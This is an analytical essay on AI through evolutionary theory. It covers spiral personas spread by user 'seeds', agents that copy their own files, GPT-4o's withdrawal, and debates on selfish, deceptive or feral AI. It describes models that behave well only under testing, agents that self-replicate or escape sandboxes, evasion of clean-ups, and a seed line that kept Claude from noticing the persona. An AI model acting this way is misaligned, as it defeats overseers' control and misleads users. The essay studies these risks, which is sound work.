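The fullest description is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She read hundreds of user accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded cases by hand. Many users had posted texts by AI personas with the same unusual interests. The personas claimed to be self-aware, called for AI rights, and repeatedly wrote about recursion and "the Spiral", a quasi-religious symbol of growth and unity among AIs. Lopez named these "spiral personas".

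Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases over the next few months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o. That model had been available since May 2024, so she suspects that an update on 27 March 2025 was responsible. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the start of the increase.

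The timing and order varied, but in a typical case a user reported in April that their ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user posted the persona's manifesto on Reddit and began signing posts jointly with the persona, as a "dyad". In June the pair started a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July the AI was writing almost everything on some accounts, and two personas might converse through users who pasted each persona's replies to the other. Many cases faded in August, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o.

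Users shared two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt designed to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a fuller record of a particular persona, which lets it continue in a new conversation or a different model. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up Lopez wrote in March 2026, users moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. She had also tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time. She didn't report how often other mystical prompts would have done the same.

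Lopez had recorded 115 cases when she published her first post, and she guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all. Even the higher figure is about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users. One person chose and interpreted the cases. They came from public posts, so the sample leaves out people who kept their personas private and probably exaggerates how strongly these personas lead people to post. Lopez also found few complete transcripts, so it is hard to know what most users had typed before their persona appeared. In her first post, she called projects "a very consistent development", but in CivAI's article she said that about 30 percent of cases had one.

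### Longevity, fecundity and fidelity of a seed

A seed can stay on a website for years, but its longevity as a replicator depends on whether people keep making new copies from old ones. Lopez recorded accounts but didn't trace which copies came from which, so we don't know how many users any seed passed through.

Fecundity seems to have been low. Lopez describes many forums with about ten subscribers, where only the founder posted and almost nobody voted. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, also reports that many accounts drew little or no response. A seed can persist by copying alone only if each user leads, on average, to at least one more. If each user posts it in five forums with ten readers each, and one reader in a hundred tries it, each user leads to half a new user on average. A hundred users would lead to 50, then 25, and the line would soon die out, like a strand of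 Spiegelman's RNA that couldn't keep up with the dilution.

Fidelity is perfect when a user pastes a seed unchanged. It is lower when a persona writes a new seed or a user writes one after reading several others. A commenter on Lopez's post wrote a seed after reading others, and it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without an instruction not to respond until it could "see", the model detected something odd and did not adopt the persona. That instruction was "for" the persona in the same sense that *egt* is "for" dying high in a tree, though the evidence is one person's informal test.

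Messages made of symbols seem to be much worse replicators. Lopez asked several models to translate a message consisting mostly of emoji, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. The translations shared vague themes of free thought and community but differed in nearly everything else. One model's translation was about protecting human imagination from machines, while another model usually answered that the message had no meaning.

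The seed is therefore a possible replicator, and the interactor is the user together with the running model, because their conversation determines whether the seed gets posted again. The user controls the copying, although the model often suggests it.

### What a prompt calls up

A seed may produce a persona without containing much of it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters when it first learns to predict text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, it has to represent what each wants. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet.

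Marks and colleagues support this with experiments in which training changed a model's character in unexpected ways. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a model becomes more like whichever character best fits its training. A programmer who adds security flaws unasked is probably malicious, whereas one who adds them on request is just following instructions. The researchers are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

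A prompt can similarly make one character more likely than another, with no change in the weights. A seed might then only cue a spiral persona that the model could already produce. A commenter on Lopez's post compared this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. Little information passes from one protein to the next, because the second could already fold that way. In Zachar and Szathmáry's terms, such a seed would be a replicator but not an informational one, unless changes in its wording also passed to later seeds.

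A spore probably carries more information, since it can specify a name, a history and a writing style. Another commenter reported condensing a persona into a short "personality sigil" that restored the persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though it worked less well in models that reason step by step before answering. This is one user's impression, and nobody compared the personas independently.

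### Copying or repeated invention

The personas could resemble one another without any copying between users if similar models responded to similar conversations in similar ways. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a screenwriter who was using ChatGPT for ordinary writing in the spring of 2025. By her account, it told her without prompting that it had been with her through many lifetimes, and she came to believe she was living in "spiral time". Nothing in her story suggests that she had pasted in a seed, though she may have forgotten an earlier conversation that led to the claim.

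Evidence from other models also favours repeated invention. Anthropic found that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, their conversations tended to drift towards spirituality and sometimes filled with spiral symbols. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, before the wave of posts. The model can't have learned the behaviour from those posts, although a prompt could have supplied some of the content.

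In CivAI's article, Lopez wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o could produce it without a seed. She had already said in comments on her first post that the AI might be producing the personas independently. Users seemed absorbed in their own personas and rarely posted about anyone else's. Some were upset to find that other people had the same supposedly private insights, which is hard to explain if they had knowingly copied those insights.

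The timing also fits an update to GPT-4o, which could change conversations for all its users within days. If ten users had started a chain of copying and their number had doubled every week, it would have taken nine weeks to pass 5,000. But exponential growth can also look sudden, and Lopez's records are too sparse to show which happened.

Another explanation is that users seek these personas out. Lopez thought an interest in mysticism, heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, and mental illness were among the strongest predictors. Some personas opposed spiralism and seemed to reflect their users' own views. TechRepublic also cites research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity moved models away from their usual assistant persona much more than coding and writing did. People who ask a chatbot about its inner life could therefore get similar answers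 without reading one another's posts.

These explanations can apply to different stages of the same case. GPT-4o might produce a persona from scratch for a user who enjoys mystical conversation, and the user might then copy that persona into Claude with a spore. Copying seems a more convincing explanation for a persona's move between models than for its first appearance.

Full transcripts with dates would show whether a user had pasted in or read a spiral text before the persona appeared. A misspelling or arbitrary string of symbols shared by two users' personas would be even better evidence of copying, because the personas probably had a source in common. Hintze traced copying in his self-replicating texts this way, through a garbled word that all the offspring inherited. If the personas arose independently, their similarities should depend on which version of which model people used, not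 on which posts they had read.

Researchers could also run an experiment without human subjects. They would start thousands of fresh conversations, giving some a real seed, some an equally mystical text by someone who had never seen a seed, and some an ordinary text. If spiral personas appeared in 50 percent of conversations with seeds and 45 percent of those with other mystical texts, the copied wording would add little to the effect of mystical language in general. One commenter's informal trials point that way. Randomly generated new-age text made two models respond more mystically, although scrambled passages from esoteric books did not.

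The researchers could then replace the spiral in a seed with another image, such as a ladder, and have each persona write the seed for the next conversation. If ladders were still there after ten rounds, the image would be passing from seed to seed through the text. If spirals came back, the model would be supplying them by default, even though the seed had contained a ladder.

### A kind persona and a harmful pattern

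In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) assumes that something gets copied. He argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. In the terms used for the moth, the persona is part of the pattern's phenotype.

A persona's good intentions are therefore weak evidence of what the pattern is selected for. A persona might sincerely ask for friendship and peaceful coexistence, and users might pass on its text because it seems kind, even if they lost sleep or their jobs from using it. Personas that express suffering might also spread well, whether or not anything suffers. Douglas concludes only that we should stay careful even when a persona is kind, not that we should ignore what personas say.

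He expects the amount of harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A parasite may spread faster by taking more from its host, but not if it disables the host too soon.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm that selection would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | To keep coming back | Low |
| Posts on forums | To stay well enough to post | Higher |
| Training data for future models | To upload the text | Highest of the routes that need a user |
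| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit from this route |

Suppose a mild text leads each user to post once a week for 30 weeks, making 30 posts, while a harsher one leads each user to post ten times a week but give up after two weeks, making 20. If one post in 25 attracts a new user, each user of the mild text brings in 1.2 new users on average, so the text spreads. Each user of the harsher text brings in 0.8, so that text dies out. But Douglas notes that dramatic behaviour also attracts attention. If the harsher text's posts were twice as effective, each user would bring in 1.6 new users, and would do so in two weeks instead of 30.

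### Douglas's predictions

Douglas made four predictions that can be compared with what happened later in 2026:

- **Specialised strains.** Different variants should come to rely on different routes, platforms and kinds of user. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if single personas often combined several routes, that would count against him.
- **Stable behaviour, changing style.** Features that help a pattern spread, such as sharing seeds and asking for continuity, should persist. Spirals and alchemical symbols should be more likely to drift or disappear.
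- **Evasion.** If companies suppress these personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- **A split in harm.** Mild and severe cases should both continue, with fewer in between. He was least confident about this.

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions directly, and the indirect evidence gives the first two little support. In August 2026, TechRepublic, drawing on a report in The Verge, still described a single movement centred on the Spiral. This is weak evidence, because reporters looking for spiralism will find spirals and may miss variants without them. The routes were also mixed in Lopez's 2025 cases. One set of instructions she decoded from a conversation between two personas included plans for posts on X, Reddit and Medium.

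There is little evidence that a religion called Crustafarianism is a new variant. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes how it appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with imagery of lobsters instead of spirals. Moltbook opened in January 2026, before Douglas published his predictions, and there is no sign that its texts descended from spiral seeds. It was also hard to tell which Moltbook posts people had written or heavily prompted.

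The symbols and encoded messages of 2025 were some precedent for evasion, but there is no clear evidence that selection has improved it since. To test the split in harm, researchers would need to measure harm among private users as well as those who post.

TechRepublic reports that spiral posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, though Lopez said that about half of the accounts she had originally recorded were still active. A commenter on Douglas's post argued that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers, which suggested habits trained into GPT-4o rather than a pattern that could move between models. This seems plausible, but a virus would also become rare if its main host disappeared. A better test would be whether people who had never used GPT-4o became new cases after trying seeds on other models.

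Douglas acknowledged that in a small population there might be too few rounds of copying for strains to diverge, and that parasitology would then not be a very useful guide to what happened next.

### Users' posts as an extended phenotype

A user who reposts a seed makes another copy of the replicator. The act of posting it could be an extended phenotype, like a caterpillar's death in a treetop, if the seed leads users to share it more often than they would share a rival. A poem or a campaign for AI rights would count as one only if it brought that seed more copies.

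The commenter nostalgebraist objected to Lopez's comparison with parasites. He argued that if users believe a persona is conscious and in danger, posting on its behalf is misguided altruism, and that an account that leaves out their beliefs can't predict which texts will spread. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host is willing. The extended phenotype fits both views, because it requires neither harm nor an unwilling host. A seed can affect posting through a user's beliefs, as a virus gene affects a caterpillar's climbing through its hormones.

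To test this, researchers could give volunteers one of two seeds that differed in a single line and count how many people posted each version. Lopez thinks such a study might be acceptable if participants gave informed consent, but suspects that the necessary warnings would deter most susceptible people. Until somebody makes such a comparison, calling users' posts an extended phenotype is only a hypothesis.

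### Agents defined by text files

Some AI agents could pass on their defining texts without a person's help. OpenClaw is free software that gives a language model continuous use of a computer. According to UNU's *the lobster in the machine*, it can read files, browse the web, send emails and run commands while its owner sleeps. The agent's character comes from a few text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent starts every session by reading one of these files, SOUL.md, which describes its personality and values.

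In March 2026 a writer known as eggsyntax, in *Personality Self-Replicators*, pointed out that such an agent has very little to copy. The files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents take up about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights might take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much. In the simplest case, an owner asks an agent to copy itself. The agent uses the owner's account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own files across and starts the new agent. The model's weights stay where they are, and both agents send their requests to the company that runs the model.

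The files are a much clearer case of a replicator than a spiral seed. A computer copies them exactly, including any changes agents have made to their own files as they work. The interactor is the running agent, including the model it uses. If an agent switches to another model, the same files may produce different behaviour, just as removing *egt* has different effects in different combinations of virus and caterpillar.

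An owner who asks for a copy still controls the copying. eggsyntax was concerned about agents that nobody supervises, which would have to find free servers or earn money to pay for them. Agents that did this well and made more copies would become more common, whatever goals were written in their files. Hosting companies could shut down the agents' servers and model providers could refuse their requests, though an agent might then switch to a model that anyone can download. eggsyntax expected harms like those of computer viruses, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, but wrote that the threat had not yet materialised.

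## AI products and companies: who selects, and what is selected

Most AI systems reach people as products, and companies decide which models to offer and for how long. Users can influence those decisions, as OpenAI discovered when it withdrew GPT-4o.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that only ChatGPT's original model had been the default for so long. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

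Many users objected. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), they complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this second withdrawal lasted. It said it had brought the model back after the first because some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

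The 0.1 percent figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. The posters were committed campaigners, so their reasons may not be typical. They posted most around the model's final retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

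### Instances, versions, products and companies

GPT-4o's history looks different depending on what we think was selected.

| What was selected | What gets copied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | The weights, exactly | OpenAI stopped running GPT-4o in ChatGPT, restarted it and stopped again |
| The model version | The weights, or traits passed on through data and training | GPT-4o lost its place to newer versions |
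| The product | Software, features and settings | ChatGPT continued with different models |
| The company | Training code, data, methods and staff knowledge | OpenAI continued and changed its later models |

All instances of a model version have the same weights, so a conversation that goes well doesn't make one instance's weights more common than another's. Selection requires a choice between versions. A version can reasonably be called an interactor in Hull's sense, even though its instances run on many machines, because users' preferences and the company's decision to withdraw it apply to the whole version.

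GPT-4o's warmth could have passed to its successors without its weights. OpenAI said that users' feedback had improved the newer models' personality, but not how. If engineers fine-tuned the old weights, the newer models inherited them directly. If they trained the newer models on GPT-4o's conversations, the warmth passed through text. They might also have reused a training method that had produced warmth before, in which case the method was the replicator. Or staff might have remembered what users liked and found a new way to produce it, as a firm might imitate a competitor's product without knowing how it is made.

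An arbitrary quirk could help distinguish these possibilities. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o shared an odd turn of phrase that nobody had asked for, that would suggest inheritance through weights or data. Warmth alone is weak evidence of inheritance, because OpenAI was trying to produce it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) counts all these routes as "retention", since selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Even developers who train a model from scratch reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. The company and the product need separate treatment because a company can survive by adopting a rival's technology, even if its own code doesn't spread. In Hendrycks's example of web browsers, Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Google's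 Chrome.

Users' protests might count as an extended phenotype of GPT-4o's weights, because they got the weights running in ChatGPT again. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. To test this, we would need to know whether warmer versions are generally harder to withdraw, which one reversal that lasted six months doesn't establish.

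The same trait counted against GPT-4o. OpenAI listed less "emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5, Wu notes, and a member of its technical staff wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. The company, which controlled the servers, was selecting by a different standard from its users.

### Hendrycks's case that competition favours selfish AI

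Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks companies will have less control than this suggests. He argues that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. An AI that takes over a person's task and leaves them without a job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs, when the new AIs happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

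Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. Suppose the lawful agent earns its owner 100 a month. The other earns 110, but has a 5 percent chance each month of incurring a fine of 100. It earns 105 on average, so companies that use it can grow faster and others will copy them. A fine of 400 would reduce its average to 90 and favour the lawful agent. But if the lawbreaking agent got better at hiding and the risk fell to 1 percent, it would average 106 even with the larger fine.

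Hendrycks argues that competition would also push companies to hand over more decisions to AIs, because checking an AI's work takes time and money. He doubts that the processes that make animals cooperate would protect people. Animals often help relatives or those who can return the favour, and a much more capable AI might have little to gain from us. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and suggests constraints on AIs, careful design of their motivations, and institutions that reward cooperation.

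### Domestication and degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria.

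One test for domestication is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to train, release and withdraw, so AI is domesticated by this test. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI for killing, as people have bred some dogs for fighting.

Boudry and Friederich also use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. Each of its parameters describes one way a population can be closer to or further from a clear case. The table applies five of them to moths and to commercial AI models.

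| Parameter | Peppered moths | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| How accurately do traits pass on? | Very accurately, with rare mutations | Exactly when people copy weights, less predictably between versions |
| How much variation is there? | Plenty, from mutation and sex | Plenty, mostly from developers' changes |
| Do small changes have small effects on success? | Usually | Not always |
| Does success depend on the individual's own features? | Yes, when birds hunt by sight | Partly, but price and default settings matter too |
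| Do only specialised parts reproduce? | Yes, eggs and sperm | No fixed equivalent |

The fourth parameter matters because outside events can help decide what succeeds. GPT-4o, for example, lost many of its users when OpenAI changed the default model, and a model's default status is not a feature of its weights. Populations can also fall short by producing no new variants. Most computer viruses copy themselves very well but have this limitation, so Boudry and Friederich consider them marginal cases.

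They add that AI companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes their lines of descent, and that engineers can make large planned changes. Most important, people with foresight choose what to keep. These differences make AI development a less typical case of Darwinian evolution, but to predict what it will produce, we also need to know what people select for and how well they can detect it.

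Competition doesn't have to make products dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Security failures contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the bombing of one of its flights in 1988. The comparison is weaker for products whose harms users enjoy or don't notice. For example, some users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

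### Breeders, ecosystems and many selectors

In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, as given in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear that AI development is moving from the first towards the second. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that people should keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

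This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in May in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a commentary in the journal that had published the paper. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how much control people have now and how easily they could lose it.

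Müller and his co-authors object that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which variants spread. A company might select for obedience, but a platform might then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners also made their own choices, and their different tastes produced different breeds instead of one selfish type.

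Boudry is right that having several selectors doesn't make selection blind, but those selectors may still favour the same traits. Farmers who want different kinds of apple may all prefer trees that survive frost, and users with different aims may all prefer an agent that keeps working despite attempts to stop it. On Hugging Face, models that different developers derived from the same parent tended to change in similar ways. Those changes were in things like licences and languages, so we don't know whether traits that make models harder to control also tend to change in similar ways.

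Müller and colleagues also argued that people breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas they select AI for intelligence. Boudry replied that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill can exist without a wish to dominate. The example is less reassuring about agents that can run commands, spend money and use other people's computers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

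### Testing by behaviour, and deception

In July the two sides also argued about how people judge what they are selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers can see how a system behaves but can't work out everything it might do from its internal structure. Testers could therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

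In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always worked this way until recently, selecting dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about DNA. This is true, but it doesn't make rare failures easier to find. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeders have accidentally produced poisonous potatoes.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, we need about 3/p trials. For a failure that happens once in a million uses, that means about three million trials that resemble real use. A model used a billion times a day would fail this way about a thousand times a day, which may or may not matter, depending on what the failure does.

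Deception makes testing harder still. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry denies that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wing pattern fools a bird leaves more copies of its genes, but a deployed language model does not leave more copies of itself by fooling a user. It produces what looks like deception because it learned from text that people wrote.

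This distinction is useful, but Boudry draws it too sharply by looking only at deployed models. Suppose a company tests ten versions and releases the one that appears safest. A version that behaves well only when it detects a test is more likely to be released, and if it is released, its weights are copied onto many servers. Its deception has then affected its replication, as the moth's pattern did, even if the model has no desire to survive. Selection would build up such a trait only if this happened repeatedly and later versions inherited the trait.

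Boudry replies that deception currently reduces a model's chances, because companies notice it and train against it. This factual claim holds only for the deception they notice. In the example of the lawbreaking agent, raising the fine helped while the risk of detection was 5 percent, but not when it fell to 1 percent.

### How close AI is to uncontrolled copying

Müller and colleagues cite Pan's experiments, in which AI systems copied themselves. They also cite *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which models exploited weaknesses in other machines to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. A commenter on Boudry's essay cites an incident in which a system running OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging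 Face.

This evidence is strongest on the ability to copy and escape. Sustained evolution would also require copies to obtain computing power for many generations and to pass on changes that affect their success. Some of Hintze's self-copying models stopped mutating, which left selection with no new variation to act on. Agents that rewrite their own files would produce variation more easily, but they would still need computers to run on.

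Boudry thinks that AI will probably go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, and supports banning self-replicating agents. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues emphasise that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose a clean-up removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of a rare evasive kind. If there are 999,000 ordinary copies and 1,000 evasive ones, two clean-ups leave about 100 ordinary copies and 250 evasive ones. The total has fallen from a million to about 350, as Boudry would expect, but most of the survivors are now evasive. If they can multiply between clean-ups, the next clean-up will be much less effective.

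The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. They had earlier asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. When Boudry objected that the coronavirus had long been evolving in the wild, they explained that they meant a foreseeable danger that stricter regulation could have limited. Boudry doubts that anyone could have foreseen all the ways such a virus might emerge, and warns that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to genetically modified rice led to illness. More evidence about AI would narrow this disagreement, but people could still weigh the same risks and benefits differently.

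### What depends on the meaning of "selfish"

Boudry and Friederich would call an AI agent selfish if it treated its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, as a goal regardless of what its designers wanted. Hendrycks's definition doesn't require such a goal. If GPT-4o's warmth kept the model in use while harming some of its users, Hendrycks would count the warmth as selfish and Boudry and Friederich would not, though they could all agree on what happened.

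Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the ingredient that makes users high. Boudry thinks this is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us by making poodles fluffy. Calling such genes selfish isn't false, since they spread because people liked their effects, but people's preferences already explain what happened. We can't tell from the choice of words whether the plant harms its users.

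Other disagreements do depend on evidence: whether many users' choices favour the same dangerous traits, whether companies detect deception often enough to select against it, and whether agents can keep copying themselves without help. An AI could do great harm in Hendrycks's sense without acquiring a drive to survive, so showing that current models lack such a drive answers only part of his argument.

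### Thresholds for evolvable systems

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system, including the software around the model:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass on;
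- how new variants arise;
- what makes some variants spread more than others;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of descent for these components. The records would show, for example, whether a later model's warmth came from old weights, old data or a fresh attempt, which is unclear from GPT-4o's history. Conditions for release would include a ban on unsupervised deployment, a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own, and shutdown tests planned in advance.

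These conditions are clear, but most are prohibitions rather than thresholds. An especially useful measure would be the average number of working copies an agent makes before somebody shuts it down. As with a seed that users pass on, copies become more common only if this average is above one, and quicker shutdowns lower it. Regulators would have to estimate the average in a closed environment, and a new version could quickly make the estimate out of date.

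### People and AI inherited together

Müller and colleagues describe AI becoming a separate population that might dominate people. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether people and AI could become parts of one evolving individual. The ancestors of our cells did something similar when one microbe began living inside another. The inner microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, and the two now reproduce together.

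In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that such a transition could begin with a simple social rule. Each child would receive an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children than others, and children inherited both parts, selection could act on the combination.

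Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold, and illustrates it with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put red and green strains together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the resulting communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, both strains survived. The communities could not reproduce by themselves, but the researchers' procedure gave them parents, offspring and some inheritance. Rainey expects that continued selection would eventually favour bacteria that maintained the mixture themselves.

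In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) asks how something a lineage produces, as people produced AI, could become part of a new individual. He describes three possibilities. AI systems that don't reproduce could change which people do well, without forming joint individuals. AI lineages that evolve independently could become partners of people, as separate species sometimes do. Or children could inherit AI as part of their upbringing, as he proposed earlier. The last two could produce joint individuals, because the combination of person and AI would have offspring that resembled it.

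Fidelity would be a problem for the inherited device. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, and at that rate a 25-year human generation would span about 14 models. A child might inherit a parent's saved preferences and conversations, but a different model would probably use them, with different effects. Selection would also be slow. A combination that gave its carriers 5 percent more children than others would take 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to rise from 1 percent of the population to half. Rainey is right that people could set up the inheritance rule soon, but a new kind of individual would take much longer to evolve.

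Businesses could change faster. Rainey points out that they compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new business would resemble the old one, and markets could favour the combinations of people and AI that made the most successful copies. Franchises already do something similar with manuals and training, but an AI system would make the copying more accurate.

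Rainey warns that people might end up like mitochondria, essential but no longer in control. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the broader idea, which he developed with Michael Hochberg, as speculative. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell, whereas employees can still resign and start a competing business with what they know. That would become harder if the AI held most of the knowledge and the employees had never learned to work without it.
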